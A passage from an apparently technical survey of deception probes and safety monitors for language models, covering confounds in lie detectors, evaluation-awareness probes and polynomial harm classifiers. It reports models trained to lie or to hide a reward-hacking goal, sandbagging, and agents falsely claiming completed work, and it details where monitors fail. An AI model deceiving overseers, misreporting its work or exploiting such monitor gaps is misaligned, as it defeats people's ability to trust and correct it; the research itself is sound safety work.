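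With the original instructions, the average AUC over ten tests was 0.689. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie about facts they know, the AUC was 0.374, so honest replies tended to get higher deception scores than lies. Instructions about lying under pressure raised this AUC to 0.697.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than particular content. Their examples also fit another explanation, in which the probe learns whatever the instruction changes, including the adoption of a role. The original probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when the model played a Boeing spokesperson under orders to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive had asked whether Boeing had known about the 737 MAX's software problems. A probe trained on instructions about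 overt lies did not flag the answer. The researchers suggest that the original probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

### Role-play, obedience and likelihood

A larger experiment supports that suggestion. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most separated the characters' false answers from an ordinary assistant's true ones, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When true and false answers both followed the character prompt, the AUC of Apollo's probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

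They then built three tests in which the truth conflicts with a suspected cue:

- **Obedience.** The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer is "[11]", which follows it.
- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
- **Character's belief.** The prompt says that a character privately believes something false, without telling the model to say it.

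The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank true answers as less honest than false ones.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Short role-play scenes (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
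| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The obedience column is the most striking. Developers train models to be honest, so a lie usually breaks a rule the model has learned, and von Klinski and colleagues think the probes confuse dishonesty with rule-breaking. The new probe was trained on examples in which the instructions demand a wrong answer, so its perfect score for obedience is expected. Its 0.976 on the character test is better evidence, because it was not trained on characters. Other cues probably remain, since the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 31B was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 with the same character prompt.

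Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, even when the user has asked the assistant to play a flat-earther. Someone who cares only about intent to mislead could reject that definition, but their objection would not explain the score of 0.328 on the character test. Neither answer in that test is meant to mislead anyone, so a detector that responds only to intent should score about 0.5.

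The likelihood test is also relevant to where a reply comes from. Many training sets attribute replies to the model that it didn't write, and a probe could learn to separate text the model would have written from text it wouldn't. Style is a related cue, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites work in which training on a wider range of styles fixed a failing probe.

Jayabahu's own experiment shows how easily a researcher can misread a failing probe. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on these could be tracking either one. They are perfectly confounded, like drains and disease in the X-ray experiment. With rivals the two are always opposite, so for any such probe

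AUC for the required answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. The probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and the prompt states the secret outright, so the result shows only that the truth was still readable in the activations. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to hide what it knows.

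A probe can also detect the topic of deception instead of the act. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain how this could happen when researchers use a model's written reasoning to label its responses as deceptive. Every positive example then contains words about deceiving someone, and a probe could learn to detect those words. It might flag a novelist's notes on a con artist and miss a model that deceives without writing about it.

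### Probes for evaluation awareness

Related probes try to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, because test results are misleading if the model behaves well only in tests. The usual training data contrasts benchmark questions with messages from real users, which also differ in layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the effect of layout from that of source by rewriting user messages as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

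| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Format balanced | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe evidently responded to the format. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the original prompts, and rewriting user messages in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the cue seems to be a fixed layout.

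The success of the balanced probe is less certain. All the user messages, rewritten or not, came from one collection, ShareGPT, and the test prompts came from others. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise ShareGPT, much as malicious-prompt detectors recognise their training datasets. Devbunova's evaluation could not rule this out because its held-out prompts came from the same sources. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as a test, although researchers use both collections to test models.

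Later studies control more carefully for format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a 2026 study of open models, accepts Devbunova's finding and adds controls for format cues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trains its probe on 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task and match in style, length and topic, and differ only in the wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. Matching the prompts removes the layout cue, but a probe could still respond to an explicit mention of a benchmark and miss a model that infers from subtler evidence that it is being tested.

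### Performance at low false-alarm rates

A monitor that reads millions of replies needs a low false-alarm rate, and a probe with a high AUC can still perform poorly at that rate. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents that used simulated email, shopping and payment services. In one task, an agent reported deleting all the emails when it had deleted none. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions and labelled the deceptive reports.

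The probe for outright false claims had an AUC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. It caught all 37 deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 21 (56.8 per cent) at 2 per cent, and only 7 (18.9 per cent) at 1 per cent. A combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive wording caught 35.9 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent.

Even these figures somewhat overstate performance, because Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but false alarms per turn. Runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, an honest run of that length would have a 28 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at the 2 per cent setting. Turns in the same run are probably related, so the true figure may be lower.

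The agents were Gemini models, but the probes used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probes therefore had no access to the deceiving model's internal state. They can detect a report that conflicts with the record or sounds like an unsupported claim of success, but they can't detect an intention to deceive that isn't reflected in the text.

Probes that read the deceiving model's activations are less accurate on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie, including some that knew the user's gender and denied knowing it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, on which guessing scores 0.5. The median for Apollo's method fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75,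 so the drop in balanced accuracy was probably due in part to a threshold that no longer suited the data. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65 in balanced accuracy. A language model that read the liars' written reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs, and had discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them.

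### What the features show

Yoo and Skapars came closest to auditing a deception probe by reading its parts. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), they trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenes and tested it on other kinds of deception. They used principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, instead of SAE features. For each of the first 100 components, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described how the two groups differed and rated how well that difference would carry over to other kinds of deception. The researchers then retrained the probe using only the 19 components that got the top rating twice.

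| Components used | AUC, insider trading report | AUC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using labels from the new test | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The improvement on insider trading is some of the best evidence that reading a detector's parts can make it more robust, since the selection used no examples from the new tests. By contrast, Fomin's attempt to switch off dataset shortcuts found by their retention scores did not help. The gain on sandbagging is small, though, and the study covers one model and one training set.

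The descriptions also show how uncertain such judgments are. Several components that the original probe weighted heavily seemed to depend on surface cues, such as an explicit "No" in place of an admission. GPT-5-mini gave a top rating to a component for hedging and defensive public-relations language, while noting that people also use such language for privacy or politeness. It gave only 3 out of 10 to a component contrasting medical and leave language with project updates. An auditor would probably have removed that component as irrelevant, yet the search that used labels from the new tests chose it for both insider trading and sandbagging.

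SAE features give a more readable list, but *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that they did not improve detection. The tests came from Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues that sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Moustafa and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B and to SAE features from the same layer. The last column gives the AUC of a probe trained on half of each test set, using raw activations after a follow-up question about deception.

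| Lie | Raw activations | SAE features | Trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misstates whether it is human or AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Model denies knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Model gives wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Model denies hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Using readable features reduced performance only slightly here, but the raw probe was barely useful to begin with. On the last test, probes for another model, Mistral Small, had AUCs as low as 0.12. Moustafa and colleagues infer that a direct fabrication and a denial of dangerous knowledge have opposite internal representations. Obedience might also explain the reversal, because a model that denies dangerous knowledge is doing roughly what its safety training taught it. Reading the features with the largest weights might help decide between these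 explanations, but the researchers leave the study of individual features to later work.

A small independent experiment looked at individual features in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in a reward system and hide that goal. It compared 3,573 pairs of replies, in which one reply concealed the goal and the other confessed it. After a correction for the number of features tested, 43 of the 65,536 SAE features differed significantly between the two kinds of reply, although one of the five listed as examples misses the stated cut-off. The researcher then ran the same replies through the original Llama, which had no such goal. The table shows how much higher each feature's average activation was in the concealing replies than in the confessing ones.

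| Feature | Trained model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| 53054, praise such as "That's an excellent question" | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 6725, phrases such as "As an AI language model" | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 33404, no description given | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 57634, no description given (not among the 43) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

The comparison with the original model is more useful than the feature descriptions. The original model had nothing to conceal, so the differences it shows must come from the wording of the replies. Feature 57634 is therefore a poor sign of concealment, and wording also accounts for about half of the effect for praise. The effect for AI self-description appears mostly after training, but many honest assistants use these phrases too, so training may only have reinforced common phrasing.

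Feature 33404 is the best candidate for a real sign of concealment because the effect is absent in the original model. But the pairs are in the format developers use to teach a model to prefer one reply to another. If this model was trained on them, the feature could mark text the model had learned to prefer. Neither model wrote the replies during the experiment, and nobody switched the features off to see whether the model would then confess. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses SAE features to separate the signals a probe for instructed deception detects from those that cause the deception, which is not possible with only a list of 43 features.

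### Labels that depend on belief and intent

All these results depend on the researchers having labelled the deceptive examples correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind doubt that anyone can yet do this confidently for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

One difficulty is that a model may deceive by reflex. If developers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, it may do so without ever representing what Alice will come to believe. A model may also be playing a role. In one MASK scenario, it plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and calm face, which suggests that it took the request for fiction. When asked who had probably written prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI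 safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. A benchmark would label the statement "I am Qwen" a lie, although the model may have accepted it as true.

Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie partly in response to this problem. They had surveyed seven families of earlier models and found limited evidence that these held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One earlier model, trained to secretly believe that the user was female, still assumed a male user in 23 per cent of new situations. Their own models acted on the intended belief in 60 per cent of cases for one base model and 78 per cent for another. This is stronger evidence of a belief, but some labels could still be wrong.

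Mislabelled test data can make a worse deception detector score higher. Suppose researchers label 100 replies deceptive, but 30 of them are open role-play. A perfect deception detector flags only the other 70 and scores 70 per cent. A detector that flags false statements regardless of intent catches all 100 and scores 100 per cent.

An additive model trained on these labels would have a steeply rising curve for a feature such as "says something it knows is false". A reader would expect that shape and approve the curve, but the monitor would still flag actors and novelists. Clinicians could question the asthma curve because they knew from other sources that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. An auditor of a deception monitor usually has only the transcript the labeller had, and the curve adds no evidence about what the model believed.

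Some labelling errors are visible in the transcript. In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, the user says that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and told the user it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. The benchmark's rule would label this reply deceptive, even though the model admitted what it was doing. Reviewers could catch this kind of error by reading a sample of the labelled replies, but not by reading the curves.

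### Targeted probes and general detectors

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it. The best single set of instructions raised the average AUC over their ten tests from 0.689 to 0.721, and choosing the best set for each test raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because they chose the instructions after seeing the results. They also created test data for 16 known types of deception, and the matching probe beat the original probe on 12 of them but ranked among the top three on only 8. Moustafa and colleagues provide some independent support, since training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations did not give the best result on any of their four tests.

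A narrow target also makes an audit easier. If the target is whether an agent reported success after a tool had failed, researchers can check the labels against the agent's log without settling what the agent believed. The auditor can also say in advance which features should matter.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at FAR.AI, argues for a general detector because nobody may know in advance how a dangerous model will lie. The team worries most about a misaligned model that passes its evaluations by deceiving the evaluators. A reliable lie detector would let developers find such failures, change the training and test again, instead of having to get the training right the first time. The team argues that strategic deception probably requires a consistent internal representation of the truth being hidden, which a detector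 could find, but acknowledges that making a probe work beyond its training data is an open problem.

How much a confound matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as a 95 per cent probability that a model lacks a certain goal. A probe that responds to general misbehaviour could still be a useful auditing tool if the misbehaviour accompanies the lies that matter. It could not support claims of the stronger kind, which Cooney and colleagues consider well out of reach. A general detector would also have to recognise when a model both believes a statement to be false and means to mislead someone with it, and separate curves for belief and intent may not be enough to represent that combination.

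## A polynomial monitor and the problem of interacting features

An additive model gives each feature one curve, which stays the same whatever the values of the other features. The curve can mislead when the meaning of one feature depends on another, as the meaning of a false statement depends on the speaker's intent. The usual remedy is to add terms for pairs of features. One published safety monitor does this on a large scale, so it provides direct evidence about this approach, although it combines raw activations instead of SAE features.

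### Two flat curves

Suppose a monitor checks whether AI agents report truthfully on their work. It has two yes-or-no features: whether the agent says the task succeeded, and whether a tool returned an error. Suppose also that the four combinations are equally common in the training data.

| Agent reports success | Tool returned an error | False reports | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 90% | +2.2 |
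| No | Yes | 10% | −2.2 |
| Yes | No | 10% | −2.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 90% | +2.2 |

The two features predict the outcome well only when they are used together. Half of the agents that report success had no tool error, and 10 per cent of their reports are false. The other half had an error, and 90 per cent of their reports are false. The average is 50 per cent, the same as for agents that report failure, so the curve for reported success is flat. The curve for tool errors is flat for the same reason. The fitted model therefore gives every report a 50 per cent probability of being false and has an AUC of 0.5. Adding one term, worth +2.2 when the two features have the same value and −2.2 when they differ, raises the AUC to 0.90.

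No other choice of curves would help. In any additive model, the scores must satisfy

s(no, no) + s(yes, yes) = s(no, yes) + s(yes, no)

because each side contains the constant twice and every value of both curves once. The model therefore can't score both kinds of false report above both kinds of honest one. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Here the XOR cases are the mostly honest reports.

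The curves are exactly flat only because the groups are equal. If tools instead returned errors in 10 per cent of tasks, whichever way the agent reports, 82 per cent of failure reports would be false, compared with 18 per cent of success reports, and the curve for reported success would fall steeply. The monitor would give a claim of success after an error an 18 per cent chance of being false, although 90 per cent of such claims are false. An auditor might find the falling curve odd, but the curve wouldn't show which reports the monitor gets wrong.

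A cue can also be hidden when it has opposite effects in different contexts. Suppose some users of a chatbot say they are doctors. In questions about ordinary medicines, the claim is usually true, and the share of harmful requests falls from 30 per cent without it to 10 per cent with it. In questions about poisons, the claim is usually a cover story, and the share rises from 70 to 90 per cent. If all four groups are equally large, half of the requests are harmful whether or not the user makes the claim. The curve for the claim is therefore flat, even though the claim changes the odds of harm by a factor of nearly four in both contexts.

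If the additive model is itself the monitor, this flat curve is correct, because the monitor ignores the claim and loses only some accuracy. The danger is greater when the additive model imitates an opaque monitor, which may rely heavily on the claim in both contexts. Even then, an auditor who saw the flat curve would clear the opaque monitor. Fomin's context-dependent shortcuts, whose link to attacks changed with the choice of datasets, could similarly escape notice.

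### Pairwise terms

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed adding a small number of pair terms to an additive model. They called the result GA2M:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum contains the usual curves, and the second covers only the selected pairs. A person can still inspect each pair term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing how much the combination adds to the score. The pneumonia model with ten pairwise terms was a GA2M.

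Lou and colleagues devised a method called FAST to choose the pairs by ranking every possible one. It starts from the errors left after the program fits the single-feature curves. For each pair, it cuts each feature's range in two, making four boxes, and assigns one constant to each box. It tries different cuts and ranks the pair by how much the best version reduces the error. The program then fits full surfaces for the top-ranked pairs. In the false-reports example, FAST would find the right pair immediately.

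The 46 pneumonia features form 1,035 pairs, while the 131,072 features in the SAE that Fomin used form about 8.6 billion. If one irrelevant pair in a million looked important by chance, the list of important pairs would contain about 8,600 false leads. Data on each pair would also be scarce, because each SAE feature is active in few texts. Two unrelated features that are each active in 1 per cent of Fomin's 105,000 prompts would be active together in about ten.

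Discarding most features before looking for pairs shrinks the search, but it can also remove features that matter only in combination. RAGLens, the hallucination detector, kept the 1,000 features most informative about the label, which would leave 499,500 pairs. However, RAGLens scored each feature separately, and in an XOR neither feature alone carries any information about the label, so the filter would discard both before FAST could examine the pair. Filtering is safer when each feature in a combination also has some effect of its own.

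### Several readings of one model

Pair terms create another difficulty, because different sets of curves and pair terms can produce identical scores. Suppose a monitor adds 4 points when a prompt both mentions a toxic chemical and asks for instructions, and adds nothing otherwise. Here are three ways to write that rule, each using one curve for both features.

| Version | Constant | Curve at no / yes | Pair term, neither | Pair term, one only | Pair term, both |
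|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| B | 0 | 0 / +4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| C | 1 | −1 / +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

All three versions give every prompt the same score, but they would lead an auditor to different conclusions. An auditor who read version A would conclude that neither feature matters alone. In version B, each feature looks like strong evidence of harm, partly cancelled by the pair term. In version C, each feature looks like moderate evidence of harm.

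Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, argue that nobody should interpret such a model before fixing a convention. Theirs is that a pair term may contain only what single-feature curves can't express, which makes version C the correct one if the four combinations are equally common. They call the conversion purification. It treats the pair term as a table, with one feature's values as rows and the other's as columns:

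1. Subtract each row's average from the row, and add it to the row feature's curve at that value.
2. Do the same for the columns and the column feature's curve.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero, then move the average of each curve into the constant.

Purification never changes the scores, because it adds to other terms whatever it removes from one. Lengerich and colleagues show that, after purification, "both features are present" and "at least one is present" have pair terms of equal size and opposite sign, both with the XOR pattern. XOR is the only pure interaction possible between two yes-or-no features.

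The averages, and therefore the purified curves, depend on how common each combination is. If each feature in the example were present in only 10 per cent of prompts, independently of the other, each curve would rise by 0.4 points instead of 2, and most of the effect would stay in the pair term. SAE features are usually inactive, so their curves would tend to understate rules of this kind. The curves could also change when an auditor tested the same monitor on a different collection of prompts.

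This matters on real data, as Lengerich and colleagues found when they fitted boosted trees to California house prices and drew the pair term for latitude and longitude. Before purification, the heat map showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification moved the general effects of latitude and longitude, which came from the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas, into their own curves, and the error disappeared.

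GA2M fits the curves first and then fits the pair terms to the remaining errors, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the curve for age but clearly changed the one for blood urea nitrogen, which appeared in many pairs. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals, because the pair terms had been hiding the irregularities. An auditor looking for suspicious jumps should therefore purify the model before reading its curves.

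### How the polynomial monitor works

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a monitor for harmful prompts that includes every pair of activations, every group of three, and so on up to five. They call it a truncated polynomial classifier. Its score is

s = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

where z is the list of activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. The constant and the first sum make up an ordinary linear probe. The second sum multiplies activations in pairs, so the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

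The team trained the monitor one degree at a time:

1. They fitted a linear probe and froze its weights.
2. They added the products of pairs and trained only the new weights, so that the total score fitted the labels as well as possible.
3. They froze those weights too, added the products of three, and continued in the same way to five.

Each training stage produces a complete monitor, so an operator can stop the calculation at any degree. For example, the operator can accept the linear probe's answer when its confidence is high and calculate the later terms only for the remaining prompts. When Oldfield and colleagues trained all the degrees together instead, the versions stopped at a lower degree were unreliable. Training in stages also lets the linear terms explain as much as they can before the pair terms are added, as in GA2M, though this doesn't guarantee that the pair terms are pure.

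A separate weight for every product would be impractical. Gemma-3-27B, one of the models in the study, has 5,376 activations per token at each layer. The table of pair weights would have about 29 million entries, and the table for groups of three about 155 billion. Oldfield and colleagues therefore replaced the sum of degree k with

λ₁(u₁·z)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·z)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·z)ᵏ

Each u is a direction in activation space that the program learns, and each λ is a weight. This is a low-rank form, meaning that 64 directions generate the entire table. It needs about 344,000 numbers for each degree above the first, or 1.4 million for the whole monitor. The weight of any pair is still easy to recover, because multiplying out the squares gives

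wᵢⱼ = λ₁u₁ᵢu₁ⱼ + … + λ₆₄u₆₄ᵢu₆₄ⱼ

The low-rank form has a surprising consequence for reading the model. The expression λ₁(u₁·z)² depends on only one number, the position of the prompt along the direction u₁, so a person could plot it as a curve. A polynomial with interactions among thousands of activations is thus also an additive model on a few hundred learned directions. The same is true of the false reports. If a and b stand for the two features, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, their product is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, and

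ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²] / 4

The interaction between a and b is a sum of two curves, one for a + b and one for a − b, so whether a model has interactions depends partly on which features its builder chooses. But most readers would not recognise "reported success minus tool error" as a concept, and the monitor's 256 directions, 64 for each degree from two to five, have no names.

### What the pairs added

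Oldfield and colleagues trained the monitors on 86,800 prompts from WildGuardMix, which includes many prompts written to evade detection, and tested them on another 1,700. The neural network in the table could combine activations in any way and had about as many weights as the polynomial. The figures are F1 scores in per cent.

| Model | Linear probe | Neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
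| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial scored highest of the three on every model, but it never beat the linear probe by as much as 1.4 points, and on Qwen it was barely ahead. Scores differed much more between the two sets of prompts used to check the monitors. The linear probe for Gemma scored 97.83 on prompts held back from the training collection but almost ten points lower on the test prompts, and the polynomial's score dropped by nearly as much.

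The polynomial's advantage was larger for some types of harm. At a later layer of Gemma, it was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe on requests for private information about individuals, and on stereotypes and discrimination. Interactions between features could plausibly matter in these categories, since a request for an address is harmless when it concerns a museum but may not be when it concerns a private person. But the 1,700 test prompts cover many categories, so each category's result depends on relatively few prompts.

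The polynomial also did better on some unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot messages, its F1 was 57.7 per cent, compared with 46.3 for the linear probe, and it wrongly flagged 8.0 per cent of harmless messages, compared with the probe's 12.5. In Fomin's study, a neural network did worse than a linear probe on new datasets, but the polynomial's results suggest that more flexible monitors don't always transfer badly.

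Many of the remaining errors on ToxicChat were harmless messages that the monitors flagged. Oldfield and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to different definitions of harm, and consider the monitor's decisions reasonable on a handful of examples they print. One is a request for a love story in which the girl dies. An auditor might suspect that the monitor relies on a spurious cue, treating any mention of death as a sign of harm, and would want to see which terms led it to flag the request.

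### Exact contributions that nobody can read

The polynomial can answer that request exactly. For a given prompt, the pair of activations i and j adds

cᵢⱼ = 2wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

to the score, where the 2 is there because the sum contains the pair in both orders. Oldfield and colleagues demonstrate this with a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb. Using only the linear and pair terms, the monitor for Gemma gives it a score of 18.11, which means odds of about 73 million to one that the prompt is harmful. The largest contributions from pairs come from activation 4830 together with 2483, and 4830 together with 4916. Each adds about 0.005. The pair of 4830 and 1960 subtracts 0.002.

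The largest of the roughly 14 million pairs contribute 0.005 each, so it would take more than 3,600 pairs of that size to add up to the score of 18.11. Some of the score comes from the linear part, but that part is a sum over 5,376 unnamed activations. Deleting the two leading pairs would have no noticeable effect, and an auditor can't tell from "4830 with 2483" whether the monitor is reacting to the bomb, the word "instructions" or the form of the request.

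The monitor still meets the definition of a glass-box model, since anyone can trace its exact computation through its parts. It lacks legibility, which requires parts that mean something and few enough of them to read. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations "are dense, and lack obvious legibility to humans". They suggest applying the polynomial to SAE features, or allowing only a few activations to interact. Using SAE features would give the parts names and make most products zero, because a product is zero when either feature is inactive. If 100 features were active in a prompt, they would form only 4,950 pairs. But the auditor would have to judge the pairs that matter across all prompts, and would have less idea of what to expect from a pair than from a single feature.

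### How much SAE features interact

Pair terms are worth this trouble only if SAE features interact strongly. The most systematic evidence is favourable to simple sums. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the separate effects of features on a language model's output predict their joint effect. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features, switched off random subsets of them, and recorded how a chosen output changed, such as the model's preference for the correct form of a verb. They tried 384 subsets, fitted a sum of single-feature effects to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128. Their measure is

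additivity residual = variation the sum fails to predict / total variation

A residual of 0 means that the effects add up. Across three models and six tasks, the typical residual was between about 0.015 and 0.08, so a plain sum predicted at least 92 per cent of the variation. Adding terms for pairs of features usually accounted for more than half of the remainder.

SAE features also seem to be a good choice for additive models. When Ma and colleagues replaced the SAE's directions with randomly rotated ones that described the same parts of the activations, the residual was higher in all 18 comparisons. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12. As with a + b and a − b, the amount of interaction depended on the coordinates, and there was less with the SAE's coordinates than with random ones.

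The residuals were much larger in other conditions. On a simple copying task, the residual was 0.18 at an early layer of Mistral, compared with 0.02 at a late one. It was larger still when the researchers steered a model, which means adding feature directions to its activations as it runs. They added 1,024 combinations of 16 features that earlier work had used to improve Llama 3.1 8B's answers to exam questions. The residual was 0.64, and accounting for pairs of features reduced it only to 0.39. Features can thus interact strongly when researchers add them to a model, even if they combine almost additively when removed from ordinary text.

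These figures describe what a language model does after the layer in question, not how a monitor should score the features. Ma and colleagues prove that the residual is zero whenever the measured output is a linear function of the activations, so a linear probe at the same layer would have no interactions by construction. Even a low residual doesn't show that harm is a simple sum of SAE features. It is more direct to fit an additive model and a model that can combine features freely to the same labels, then compare them. In the RAGLens study, the additive model performed better.

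*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that testing features one at a time can miss their combined effects. It studied three features of a small Qwen model, labeled as concerning philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at moderate strength left a recipe for tomato soup intact. Suppressing all three at that strength sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe, but with meaningless codes such as "Tomato Vc. 100+" in place of the content.

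The researchers found such codes in 7 of 72 texts. When they pushed the activations equally far in random directions, the codes appeared in 6 of 2,400. Suppressing five other sets of three features, matched for size, damaged the text in other ways but produced no codes in 360 attempts. The effect therefore seems specific to the three features, though seven texts are not many. Someone who tested each feature separately would have concluded that none of them mattered for recipes.

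Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that a feature's label may describe only part of its effect. One feature in Gemma-2-2B had a label about AI disclaimers. When they steered the model against the feature, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97 to 61 per cent, but the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6 to 100 per cent. The text remained fluent. They conclude that the label describes when the feature is usually active, not what it causes. They found no other clean example among the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen, so this kind of switch may be rare, or the method may miss it because strong steering often ruins the text.

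### Combinations inside the autoencoder

An SAE reconstructs activations by adding up its features, so it can represent an interaction between features only by giving the combination its own feature. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) uses the example of Starbucks. An ordinary SAE can learn a dedicated "Starbucks" feature, or it can activate "star" and "coffee" together, which doesn't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds products of features to the decoder, so that "star" and "coffee" together can contribute something that neither does alone.

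In four small language models, classifiers that used a single feature had an F1 about 8 per cent higher on average with PolySAE than with ordinary SAEs. The gains were smaller in the largest of the four, Gemma-2-2B, at between 0.7 and 4.7 points. These classifiers didn't use the products, but they probably benefited because the products absorb some of the effects of context and leave the individual features cleaner. That would also help an additive monitor.

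Koromilas and colleagues also found that of the about 50 million pairs formed by the 10,000 most active features in GPT-2 Small, 292,361, or 0.6 per cent, had more than a negligible interaction. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 pairs for how well the combination matched a concept made from the two features, and 12 per cent scored above 0.9. The strength of an interaction had almost no correlation with how often the two features occurred together, so the products don't simply reflect common word pairs. An auditor could perhaps use a list of interacting pairs to decide which ones to offer a monitor, instead of searching all pairs.

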